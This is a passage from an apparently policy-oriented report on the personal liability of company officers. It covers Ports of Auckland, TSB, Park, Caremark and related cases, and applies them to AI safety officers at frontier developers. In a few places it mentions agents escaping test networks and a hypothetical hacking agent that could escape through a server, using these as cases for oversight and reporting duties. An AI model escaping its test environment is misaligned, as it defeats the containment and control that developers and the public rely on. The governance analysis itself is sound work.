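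New Zealand courts have fined a director over an incident that caused no physical harm. An overloaded fishing boat belonging to Nino's Ltd, a business with about 50 staff, capsized. The company's sole director had not known the load limit, but the courts held that he should have known of an obvious risk. The sentencing judge called the offending a gross departure from industry standards, and in 2020 the High Court upheld a starting point of NZ$120,000 for the director's fine.

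Even in that case, the prosecution came only after the boat capsized. Under section 49, a regulator could prosecute an officer after a routine inspection, for instance because he had never verified anything. Such a prosecution would better test whether the duty works before an accident. Harm also affects the sentence, since judges must consider both the risk and whether anyone died.

### The death at Ports of Auckland

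Tony Gibson was chief executive of Ports of Auckland from 2011 to 2021. In 2020 the company employed about 650 people, including a health and safety team of ten. Some of its stevedores were lashers, who fasten containers to a ship and to one another, and release them for unloading. The company had identified handling loads as one of seven critical risks. To manage this risk, it required everyone to stay at least three container widths, about 7.3 metres, from a working crane.

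In the early hours of 30 August 2020, a foreman allowed two lashers to work in bays next to the ones a crane was unloading. The crane operator did not know they were there. He lifted two containers together, but one lock was still fastened, so a third container underneath came up at one corner. It broke loose and crushed one of the lashers, Pala'amo Kalati, who was 31.

The company pleaded guilty to safety offences. Maritime New Zealand, the regulator for ports and shipping, also charged Gibson under section 48, with section 49 as an alternative. The charge covered the 15 months up to the death and relied on only two of the six steps: ensuring appropriate processes, and verifying that people used them.

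Gibson knew that suspended containers were dangerous. He had once watched workers remove locks from containers hanging over the wharf, thought it unsafe, and started the search that led the port to buy special platforms for the job. He had also known since at least 2016 that the port should look for hard controls, which do not depend on people behaving well. After another worker died in a vehicle in 2018, he was on notice that the company had trouble finding out how people actually worked. In March 2019 a report to the board warned that its figures for incidents and near misses were probably incomplete because staff reported too little.

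He did not know that lashers on the night shift were ignoring the three-container rule, but the court held that he should have had a way of finding out.

Several of the port's systems were inadequate. The rule appeared in the training assessment forms but not in the manuals, and workers understood it differently. Supervisors checked the lashers at least once each shift, but the checks did not reveal what was happening. A stevedoring manager proposed reorganising the lashers into crews, each with a leader who could observe their work around the clock. His superiors rejected the proposal in 2019 without telling Gibson. Gibson supported a small trial later that year, but the company rejected the full plan again in mid-2020, and an attempt to put coaches on the night shift that July soon lapsed.

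According to Gault, a reasonable officer in Gibson's place would have recognised the weaknesses in how the port managed the zones around its cranes and done more to fix them. That officer would have put an appropriate zone into effect and had someone measure whether the night shift kept to it. Gibson was not expected to supervise lashers himself or know every operating procedure. The port introduced extra physical controls soon after the death, which suggested that they had been available earlier.

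### The conviction and the appeal

The judge convicted Gibson in November 2024 after a seven-week trial, and in February 2025 fined him NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 towards the regulator's costs. Gibson's lawyer said no court had previously convicted an officer of a large and complex organisation of failing in this duty. The High Court dismissed Gibson's appeal on 31 March 2026.

The chair of the board ranked Gibson in the top quarter of the chief executives she had worked with, and he had never refused money for safety. His lawyers argued that he was doing at least as much as his counterparts elsewhere, and that the trial judge had blamed him for the company's failures. Gault agreed that the prosecution had understated Gibson's achievements. He also thought the trial judge had too readily discounted what comparable officers were doing, because common practice is relevant evidence,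 though not decisive. But he held that good conduct in general does not excuse an unreasonable omission in one area.

The evidence had gaps. The regulator interviewed only one of the ten managers who reported directly to Gibson and nobody from the health and safety team. It never obtained the port's safety database or presented evidence of what other New Zealand ports did. Its main expert, who worked from documents, seemed to accept that the accident might not have happened with another six months of progress. All this makes the case weaker guidance for a conscientious executive trying to work out how much diligence is enough, though it doesn't show that the verdict was wrong.

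The court acquitted Gibson of a second alleged failure, which may be more relevant to AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic the port had removed the supervisors who coordinated the lashers. The prosecution said Gibson should have ensured a proper process for coordinating lashers and crane operators after this change. But its expert could not say how well New Zealand businesses generally managed such changes, and the judge could not be sure that Gibson had fallen short. Many charges could fail in the same way in a field with little settled practice.

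The exclusion-zone charge was easier to prove because the port had written down both the risk and the rule. Prosecutors could show that staff ignored a precaution the company itself had chosen, and that its chief executive had no reliable way to know this, without having to persuade the court that three container widths was the right distance. An AI developer's safety framework could provide the same kind of evidence against its executives if it contains rules definite enough for a court to tell whether someone ignored them.

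Australian courts have acquitted officers who relied on competent staff. In 2024 the District Court of New South Wales acquitted an officer who had relied on his chief health and safety adviser, and a Queensland magistrates court acquitted a managing director who had left safety to an operations manager. Gault did not think these cases conflicted with Gibson's conviction, since an officer may rely on others when it is reasonable to do so. He also insisted that a chief executive who is closely involved in operations must not face a stricter standard than one who is not, or the law would reward people for staying ignorant.

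The law firm commentary *Reasonableness does not require perfection* (2026) expected the judgment to worry many company officers. Maritime NZ's *High Court dismisses Tony Gibson appeal* (2026) summarises the lesson for chief executives of large companies as three tasks: understand the critical risks, get assurance from reliable sources that controls exist, and verify that they work. The Maritime Union of New Zealand's *Dismissal of Gibson Appeal a Major Win for Workers’ Safety* (2026) argues that the law is still too mild and calls for corporate manslaughter laws under which executives could go to prison when their failures directly cause a worker's death.

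### New Zealand's reform

New Zealand's Parliament has passed the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill, which will change the duty when it takes effect on 1 April 2027. According to the New Zealand Government's *Major overhaul to health and safety laws passes final reading* (2026), the Bill makes duties clearer for directors so that they can focus on governance instead of day-to-day management.

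Gibson's lawyers had asked for much the same distinction, arguing that section 44 requires only reasonable steps in a governance role. Gault saw no meaningful distinction between governance and management under the existing section, because a chief executive's job usually includes both. The High Court had already held in 2020, in a case about a helicopter pilot, that due diligence goes beyond governance and depends on the officer's role (Hesketh Henry, *The High Court clarifies the liability of ‘officers’*, 2021).

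There is a good argument for drawing a line between governance and operations. A director who fears prosecution over crane procedures may focus on them, though other people understand them better, and neglect the oversight that only a board can provide. She also deserves to know where her job ends. But a director who keeps strictly to governance may see only what managers choose to report. Ports of Auckland's board received a report that contained a warning that its figures were incomplete, and somebody needed to find out what was missing.

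Most of the debate is about the Bill as a whole, which also focuses on critical risks and reduces what small businesses must do. BusinessNZ welcomes the Bill in *Health and safety reforms put the focus where it belongs* (2026), saying that small firms want to keep people safe but struggle with a needlessly complex system. In *Time to scrap the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill* (2026), the New Zealand Institute of Safety Management predicts more harm and more red tape, and wants every party to promise to repeal it after the election. The Institute lists the Employers and Manufacturers Association, part of BusinessNZ's network, among those who have raised concerns.

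A change to the law will let a business treat its obligations for a risk as met if it follows an approved code of practice for managing that risk. This would make the law much more precise, and it answers much of the complaint about fair notice, at least for risks that a code covers. However, someone has to know which precautions work before they can write the code.

### The six steps for an AI safety officer

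In February 2026 New South Wales passed a law requiring businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that algorithms and AI systems do not endanger their workers' health and safety (McDonald, 2026, *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems*). Officers must exercise due diligence over all of a company's duties under the Act, including this one. The law mainly targets excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, surveillance and discrimination, so a head of safety worried about models that help strangers build weapons would need a duty written for that purpose.

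If a legislature required her to take the same six steps, she would have to keep her knowledge up to date by following research on how models fail and reading other developers' incident reports. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, an inspector could fairly ask what she had learned about agents escaping from test networks. But she can only learn what somebody has already discovered. Unlike port managers, who have known for generations that suspended loads fall, AI developers may be the first to encounter a danger when it appears in their own model.

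She could understand the company's operations, which would mean knowing which models it is training, which ones its staff already use, and who can start a test. The hazards would be harder to understand. Developers can list biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as the port listed its seven critical risks, but a new model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for. The law requires only a general understanding of the hazards, so this step is fairer than it first sounds. The duty could oblige her to know the main published categories of hazard and to ask which of them apply to each model.

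The third step, ensuring appropriate resources and processes, depends most on knowledge that AI safety lacks. People can measure a distance of three container widths and see why it helps. A safety team has no comparable figure for how many hours of testing make a model safe enough to release. This also makes it hard for a court to judge what was reasonably practicable for the company. In simple cases, the officer could still be in breach, for example if she knew that her team had too few people to run the tests in the company's own framework and never asked for more staff.

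Receiving and acting on reports requires much less foresight. She would need a channel through which engineers, outside testers and users can report strange behaviour, someone to read the reports, and a deadline for answering the serious ones. She can set these up without predicting what the reports will be about, so this step may help the company discover hazards that were missing from its list. A lack of reports would not prove that there were no problems, because people may not be reporting them, as at the port.

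An officer's compliance processes can only be as precise as the company's legal duties. Under California's SB 53, she could make sure that someone tracks the deadline for reporting critical incidents and that someone is responsible for each commitment in the company's published framework. Neither task requires her to know about undiscovered risks.

Gibson's case is most useful on the last step, verification. In May 2020 the port recorded 13 observations of lashers on the day shift and 8 on the night shift, and it had begun random, unannounced checks at night. The port counted its checks but still could not tell how often lashers broke the rule. An AI safety officer would make a similar mistake if she counted completed evaluations without asking how well staff had done them. Anthropic ran evaluations without some basic techniques in its first year under its policy, and such a count would have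 recorded them as complete.

She could have a second team repeat a sample of tests, or compare the logs with the rota to see whether the person assigned to watch a hacking agent was there. She would learn from those checks whether staff had followed the procedure, but she could do every check properly and still not know whether the procedure would contain a model with abilities that nobody has yet seen.

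## Senior managers' reasonable steps in financial regulation

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, British banks have to tell their regulators which senior manager is in charge of each part of the business before anything goes wrong. If one of those parts then breaks a rule, the regulators can fine its manager unless she took reasonable steps to prevent it. Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is mostly concerned with how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, with whether banks and insurers are sound.

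### Why Britain replaced the old rules

Few senior bankers faced personal consequences for the financial crisis of 2007–08. At HBOS, which had to be rescued in 2008, the regulator fined only one executive, Peter Cummings, who had run its corporate lending. Parliament later set up a Commission on Banking Standards, which found that managers were sheltering behind an "accountability firewall of collective responsibility" (quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality*), an example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

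Regulators already had to approve people for important jobs in finance. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) lists the problems the Commission saw in that system. Approval was mainly an entrance check, with little effective supervision afterwards. Senior managers' individual responsibilities were unclear, firms left too much of the vetting of junior staff to the regulators, and the regulators' powers to punish had gaps.

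### From approval to the duty of responsibility

Under the new regime, a firm that wants to appoint a senior manager applies to the regulators, who assess whether she is fit for the job. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which describes what she will be in charge of. Banks and other large firms also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how they divide responsibilities among all their senior managers and who reports to whom. The firm itself certifies each year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

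Conduct rules require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. If she delegates, she must choose a suitable person and oversee the work. She must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to hear.

The reach of these rules isn't entirely clear. DWF's *Consumer Duty enforcement* (2022) argues that the business for which a manager is "responsible" can include more than her formal statement lists. On that reading, the statement is a less complete guide to her duties than it appears.

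Parliament added a separate duty of responsibility. To punish a manager for breaching it, the FCA has to prove that:

- her firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- she was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which the breach occurred;
- she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

Under the duty of responsibility, a manager can be liable for a firm's breach even if the breach harmed no one. The conduct rules don't require a breach by the firm at all, since as worded, a manager who never tried to control her department breaks them even if the department complied. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) allows the regulator to act under the duty, the conduct rules, or both.

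The law that created the regime also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for a senior manager to take a decision that causes a bank to fail. A manager who takes an equally reckless decision does not commit this offence if the bank survives.

### What counts as reasonable steps

The FCA compares the manager with a competent one in the same position, at the same time and with the same responsibilities. The FCA's *Individual Accountability (Enforcement) (Duty of Responsibility) Instrument 2017* (2017) sets out 18 considerations, which cover:

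- whether her role was executive, how long she had held it, and how large and complex the firm was;
- whether she considered the available information carefully and reached a reasonable conclusion, and what she knew or should have known about the regulators' concerns;
- whether she dealt in time with problems she knew about or should have known about;
- whether she delegated to someone capable and oversaw that person;
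- whether reporting lines were clear, and whether the firm had a way of reviewing its staff's competence;
- whether she assessed the controls when she took over, kept watching them, and challenged what people told her;
- whether she understood the business, which includes getting expert advice and keeping an eye on unusually profitable people and transactions;
- whether she took part in collective decisions with care, after informing herself;
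- whether she arranged proper handovers;
- whether she followed the firm's procedures and her other legal duties, and put adequate compliance systems in place.

The item about profitable people would apply well to AI. Few managers want to find fault with whatever earns the most money, which at an AI developer may be the newest model.

However, the list is a weak guide to what a manager should do on a given day. Fourteen of the 18 considerations contain the word "reasonable" or "reasonably". The FCA doesn't rank them by importance, so Diver's complaint about unweighted factors applies in full. The list is most useful for reminding managers which questions to ask and which answers to write down.

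### The reversed burden of proof

Parliament first enacted a harsher version in 2013. If a bank broke a rule, the manager in charge of the relevant area would have been guilty of misconduct unless she could satisfy the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Proposals announced to change the Senior Managers and Certification Regimes* calls this the presumption of responsibility. The presumption never took effect. In October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, the government announced that regulators would instead have to prove that the manager had not taken reasonable steps, and the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* made the change.

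The Treasury explained that it now meant to extend the regime to the whole financial industry. It considered a presumption of guilt disproportionate because most of the new firms were small and some credit unions already covered relied on volunteer managers. It also wanted the same rule everywhere, so that no firm could gain by moving business to a less strictly regulated part of its group. This explains why a credit union's volunteer treasurer should not have to prove her innocence, but it is a poor reason to spare the head of a global bank's trading division.

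Baroness Kramer opposed dropping the reversed burden of proof, arguing in Hansard's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill [HL] Debate* (2015) that a chief executive who feared personal liability would want a board that challenged him. Lord McFall, who had served on the Commission, complained that the government had "filleted" the law before anyone could test it (Hansard). Lord Garel-Jones replied that dropping the reversed burden restored natural fairness (Hansard). In CMS's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime extension to all FS sectors* (2015), the lawyer Simon Morris called the change "the most astonishing regulatory U-turn in decades".

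Reversing the burden of proof has a practical advantage, because a manager usually knows better than an investigator what she did and why. But once she has left the company, she may no longer have access to the emails that would prove it. And if experts disagree about what reasonable care is, whoever has to prove the point tends to lose. With the burden reversed, Tony Gibson of Ports of Auckland might have lost on the point where the regulator's expert could not say what other businesses did. Many questions in AI safety are similarly unsettled, so a reversed burden would punish people for failing to prove things that nobody in their field knows. A legislature could get much of the benefit by requiring an officer to record her reasons for each approval when she gives it, and treating a missing record as itself a breach.

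### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB still used the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, and its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move it to a purpose-built platform. Sabadell's technology companies, known together as SABIS, would build and run the platform with 85 subcontractors. Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB. He was responsible for designing and managing the migration under his statement of responsibilities, and for TSB's relationship with SABIS under the PRA's outsourcing rules.

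He had some warning of trouble. TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and its mobile app, and each ran into problems. In October 2017 a report to the board raised concern that TSB still could not understand its exposure to SABIS and the subcontractors.

On 5 April 2018 SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. It said that three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had confirmed they were prepared. The fourth confirmed five days later. SABIS did not pass on the subcontractors' confirmations at the time, and all but one of them came with outstanding tasks or tests. On 17 April Abarca attested to the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers did not include SABIS's letter.

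TSB made the move that weekend. Customers had trouble using their accounts online, by telephone and in branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million of them, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) found that Abarca had broken the conduct rule on compliance. The assurances he relied on were partly forecasts, not reports of finished work. He did not check whether SABIS had examined its subcontractors' claims critically, and he did not ask for an updated letter before the final decision. He also did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early problems. The PRA concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job.

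It set the penalty at 15 per cent of his yearly income:

0.15 × £777,357 ≈ £116,600

A 30 per cent discount for settling early reduced the fine to £81,620. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, and acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier migration date. TSB paid the two regulators £48.65 million.

Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. The PRA also did not have to prove that a second letter would have prevented the failures, which came mostly from faults in configuration, capacity and coding. But its criticism is unusually specific. Abarca could have read the subcontractors' confirmations, asked what was still unfinished and shown the board the letter, all without understanding every line of code. A head of AI safety could make the same mistake by relying on a letter from an outside tester who expects the remaining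 tests to find nothing. She could notice that the tests were incomplete without foreseeing a new kind of danger.

### The money-laundering reporting officer

A head of AI safety has more in common with a money-laundering reporting officer than with a chief information officer, who runs a large department and has a project to deliver. The reporting officer oversees a financial firm's defences against criminal money. She brings in no revenue and often has to obstruct colleagues who do, so FCA rules require the firm to give her enough authority, independence, information and resources to do the work.

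In October 2016 the FCA fined Steven Smith, who had held this post at the British arm of Sonali Bank, £17,900. It also banned him from working as a money-laundering reporting officer or overseeing compliance at any regulated firm. The bank's internal auditors had warned about weaknesses, but he had reassured the board that the controls were working. He had also not impressed on senior managers that his department needed more resources. The FCA fined the bank about £3.25 million.

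Smith's failings dated from before 2016, so the FCA applied the older rules, but his post is also a senior management function under the new regime. He breached the rules by not making sure the controls worked, and the FCA didn't have to show that a criminal had laundered money through the bank. His case also supports the earlier suggestion that a safety officer should have to ask in writing for the staff she needs. The request would protect her as well as the company, because it would be evidence that she had raised the problem.

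These officers also have a narrower duty under criminal law. If a colleague's report gives an officer reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering, she must tell the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable or face up to five years in prison. She can meet this duty even if she cannot stop the laundering, because it only requires her to report a suspicion.

### How often the regulators act

The regulators have punished very few people under the regime. Between 2017 and 2024 the FCA opened 68 investigations into senior managers, closed 35 and issued final notices to two people, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. The PRA separately fined Abarca. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2024) counted at least 28 cases that the FCA had closed without action since 2022. The FCA has continued to investigate senior managers, though. Ashurst found that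 seven of a later set of 45 new investigations into individuals concerned senior managers, including three chief executives.

There may be few fines because managers behave well or because breaches are hard to prove, but either way managers have little precedent to follow. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, received the best-known fine, £642,430, in 2018. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* describes this as the only enforcement action in the regime's first seven years. The case concerned his attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, so it offers little guidance on how much checking is enough. Abarca's case is a better guide to that, but it ended in a settlement.

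### AI in British finance

Britain has no separate law on AI in finance, and the FCA relies on existing rules, mainly this regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait and see" approach. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how far senior managers need to understand the AI systems they oversee.

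RPC's *AI in financial services* says managers are worried because they must be able to show that they understand and control their part of the business. This is difficult if nobody can explain how a model reached its decision. About three quarters of British financial firms already use AI.

The FCA defended its approach in its response, published in April, which pointed to a 2024 update on how existing rules apply to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In July it published the Mills Review, in which Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, examined how AI could change retail finance by 2030. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expects the Senior Managers Regime to stay as it is, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI, and a publication on good and poor practice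 later in the year. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Review considers the present framework a credible foundation, but no longer considers it enough to supervise firms one at a time when many depend on the same AI.

Suppose a bank's head of lending uses a frontier developer's model to help decide on loans. She can test it on past applications, limit the loans it handles and switch it off, but she cannot inspect how the developer trained it. After Abarca's case, she would be unwise to rely on the developer's assurance without questioning it. If the developer refuses to tell her more, her only real choice is whether to use the model.

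Nobody at the developer has a matching duty under the regime. The Treasury can designate important suppliers as critical third parties, which brings the services they provide to the financial sector under the regulators' supervision, but designation would bind the company, not its managers. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* reports that the Committee complained about the lack of progress in designating a major cloud and AI provider.

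### A responsibilities map for a frontier developer

A frontier developer could fairly easily draw up a map showing who is responsible for training, dangerous-ability tests, releases, security, the company's own use of its models and incident response. The map could be useful even before it carried any penalties. In the earlier example of the hacking agent, the testing team is in charge of the test, and another team is probably in charge of the server through which the agent could escape. Drawing the map would force the company to decide who is responsible for the connection between the test and the server.

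A similar regime for frontier AI developers would also cover a manageable number of people. The Treasury estimated in 2015 that 340 banks and large investment firms would have about 3,100 senior managers, or roughly nine each. At that rate, five frontier developers would have about 45, few enough for a regulator to interview them all.

No regulator approves AI developers' managers or records what each is in charge of. California's attorney general can sue a developer and the European Commission can fine one, but neither has this role. A developer that kept its map of managers' responsibilities private could change it after an incident. Requiring developers to file dated copies with an existing authority would prevent that, although the authority's staff would still have to notice when a map was wrong.

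A company might also name someone without real power, making that person the liability sink described earlier. To guard against this, the FCA looks beyond formal documents to minutes, emails and recorded telephone calls. For example, a map that made OpenAI's head of preparedness responsible for releases would be misleading, and an investigator could use those records to show it.

British managers also answer for breaches of existing rules. The PRA could fault Abarca because it had detailed rules on outsourcing. The nearest equivalent for a Californian developer is SB 53's requirement that the company follow its own safety framework. A legislature could make the manager in charge of testing liable to a fine if the company skipped a test in its framework and she had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. But managers who faced fines would have a new reason to keep the framework undemanding,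 so the law would need to set some minimum requirements itself.

Before copying the British paperwork, a legislature should check which parts Britain plans to remove. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes letting firms make some senior appointments without prior approval and leaving the details of statements of responsibilities to the regulators. The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping managers individually accountable. In *SMCR+ View* (2026), Simmons & Simmons expected the necessary bill to become law by the end of 2026.

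The money-laundering officer's reporting duty would be easier to apply to AI developers than the full regime. A law could require a developer's head of safety to pass on any credible report that a model had escaped its test network, within a fixed number of days, even if her superiors disagreed. In California, she could send it to the office that already receives incident reports from developers under SB 53.

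## Personal liability of corporate officers in the United States

The United States has no general register of responsible managers like the one British banks keep, and no federal statute puts a safety duty on the staff of an AI company. But prosecutors, regulators and shareholders have pursued individuals for failing to prevent harm, using food and drug law, company law and industry-specific rules. These laws and rules differ widely in how much carelessness or dishonesty the accuser has to prove.

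### The power to prevent a violation

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager can be guilty of a crime because she had the power to prevent or correct her company's violation and failed to do so. Prosecutors don't have to show that she took part in the violation or knew about it. The doctrine developed mainly under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which makes it a crime to ship adulterated food or drugs across state lines.

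Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. A jury convicted him over adulterated and misbranded shipments, although it could not agree about the company. An appeal court reversed his conviction, but the Supreme Court reinstated it in 1943. The Court reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that customers can do little to protect themselves against bad drugs. But it refused to define which employees bear responsibility for a violation, calling the attempt "too treacherous", and left the matter to prosecutors, judges and juries. That is hard to reconcile with fair notice, because a warehouse manager reading the judgment could not tell whether it covered her.

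The Court returned to the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about insanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at Acme's Baltimore warehouse and found signs of rodents. They returned in March 1972 and found it cleaner, but rodents were still getting at the food.

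Acme pleaded guilty, but Park did not. He said he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". When the FDA wrote to him about Baltimore, the company's head of legal affairs told him that the local vice-president was already investigating, and Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

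An appeal court reversed the conviction. It held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, required proof of some wrongful action, such as gross negligence, and that the jury might have convicted Park merely for being president. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an officer's failure to use his authority is itself wrongful. The government has to show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. The Court admitted that this standard was demanding and "perhaps onerous", but thought the public could expect it of people who volunteer to run businesses that affect its health. An officer who claims he was powerless to prevent the violation must produce some evidence, but the government still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

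The reply is more convincing on Park's facts than as a general rule. Largely the same people looked after sanitation in both cities, so the 1970 letter had warned him that his reliance on them had failed before. Without that letter, it is hard to say what he did wrong. In dissent, Justice Stewart agreed that Congress could punish a careless officer, but he thought the trial judge had never told the jury to look for carelessness.

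The duty in *Park* is an outcome duty, with an exception where the outcome was impossible to achieve. Officers can be punished for a breach even if it harms nobody, because food counts as adulterated if a company keeps it where it may have become contaminated.

### Prison for the DeCosters

The due-process objection matters in practice because the offence that drew a $250 fine also carries up to a year in prison. In 2010 a large salmonella outbreak led investigators to Quality Egg, an Iowa company that Austin DeCoster owned and his son Peter helped to run. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and in 2015 a judge sentenced each to three months in prison.

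The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the Constitution forbids imprisoning people who had not known that the eggs were contaminated. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the sentences two to one. The majority held that the DeCosters were being imprisoned for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for their employees' acts, and that three months was a short sentence. It relied on the trial judge's finding that they knew or should have known about the insanitary conditions and the available remedies. One judge in the majority read *Park* as requiring negligence. The dissenting judge objected to prison without proof of a guilty mind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

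So when prison was at stake, the judges relied on evidence of negligence, which the doctrine does not clearly require. That evidence was available because egg producers know how to test henhouses for salmonella and how to respond to a positive result.

The doctrine could work for AI if a legislature attached it to a definite violation, such as a company's failure to run a legally required test, because an officer in charge of testing can make sure that the test happens. The doctrine would be harsh if the violation were releasing any model that later proved capable of causing a catastrophe. The defence of powerlessness would hardly help the officer then, because she could always have prevented the release by refusing to approve any model.

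### The duty of oversight in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic, like many large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, whose law sets the duties that directors and officers owe to the company. In *Caremark* (1996), the state's business court, the Court of Chancery, held that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches them. They can breach this duty by making no effort to set up a reporting system, or by having one but consciously failing to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings (known as "red flags").

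In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries after a 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people, alleging that the directors had set up no system to monitor food safety. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and warnings that reached managers did not reach the directors. Blue Bell responded that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because neither fact meant that the board itself was trying to monitor the risk most central to the company's business. The risk that a model causes a catastrophe is arguably as central to a frontier AI developer.

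In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers (*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, 2023). McDonald's shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of disregarding sexual harassment throughout the company and taking part in it. He argued that Delaware law recognised no such claim against an officer. The court rejected this argument, partly because a board depends on day-to-day managers for relevant and timely information.

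An officer's duty normally covers only her own area. She must make a good-faith effort to have an information system for that area, and must either deal with red flags or report them upward. This suits a head of AI safety who can find a problem but cannot stop a release, since she can meet the duty by reporting it to her superiors.

However, she breaches this duty only if she acts in bad faith, which roughly means knowing that she is neglecting her job. Even gross negligence is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win a judgment on. Shareholders have to set out specific facts about the directors' state of mind before they can question any witnesses. Even a poor reporting system is usually evidence that somebody made an effort.

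Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. They bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. Since the board normally decides whether the company sues, shareholders must either ask it to sue or show that it could not decide fairly. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports that the court dismissed the entire McDonald's suit on 1 March 2023. The court had found no adequate claim against the directors, so they remained free to decide whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst. Duane Morris (2023) attributes his escape from the suit to this procedural rule. The case established that officers have the duty, but the court never decided whether Fairhurst had breached it.

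### Directors who ignore an AI auditor

In October 2026 Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, claimed that directors who ignore an outside AI auditor's finding risk personal liability. Six companies had just promised in the White House accord to use external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so any liability would have to come from other law. For a Delaware company, the obvious candidate is the duty of oversight.

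The claim is right in a narrow set of cases. Suppose an independent auditor reports in writing that staff are skipping required tests, the directors read the report and knowingly do nothing, and the company later loses a large sum because of an untested model. Shareholders would have a good argument that the directors acted in bad faith, because such a report is about as clear a red flag as a board can receive.

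Directors who discuss an auditor's finding, get a second opinion and decide that the auditor is wrong have not ignored the finding, even if the auditor turns out to be right. Evidence of that discussion would probably defeat a suit against them.

Delaware judges have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring violations of law than for accepting business risks. In December 2020, the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers had put malicious code into its Orion product. Its shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022. The judge thought the board's oversight had been poor, but found that the shareholders had not shown that the directors allowed the company to break the law or acted in bad faith.

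An auditor's opinion that a model is too dangerous may therefore be a weaker basis for a suit than a finding that the company has departed from its published safety framework. For a large developer, such a departure violates California's SB 53. Kupor's claim is strongest when the auditor finds such a departure and weak for most other findings. In either case, directors face little risk from an oversight suit until the company has suffered a loss, because the suit's main purpose is to recover that loss.

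### Thomas Haider at MoneyGram

A regulator with power over individuals can act more directly against compliance officers in its industry. Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, which lets customers send cash between shops and other outlets around the world. Fraudsters used it to collect money from their victims, sometimes with help from outlet operators.

The Bank Secrecy Act requires such companies to have an effective programme against money laundering and to report suspicious transactions. Officers and employees, as well as the company, can face civil penalties for wilful violations. The Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider in December 2014, according to Steptoe, and the government then sued him to collect it.

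*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, lists the conduct that Haider admitted. In 2006 and 2007 his fraud department proposed a policy for disciplining or closing outlets with a high risk of fraud. He had a draft by March 2007, but the sales department objected and the company did not adopt it while he was there.

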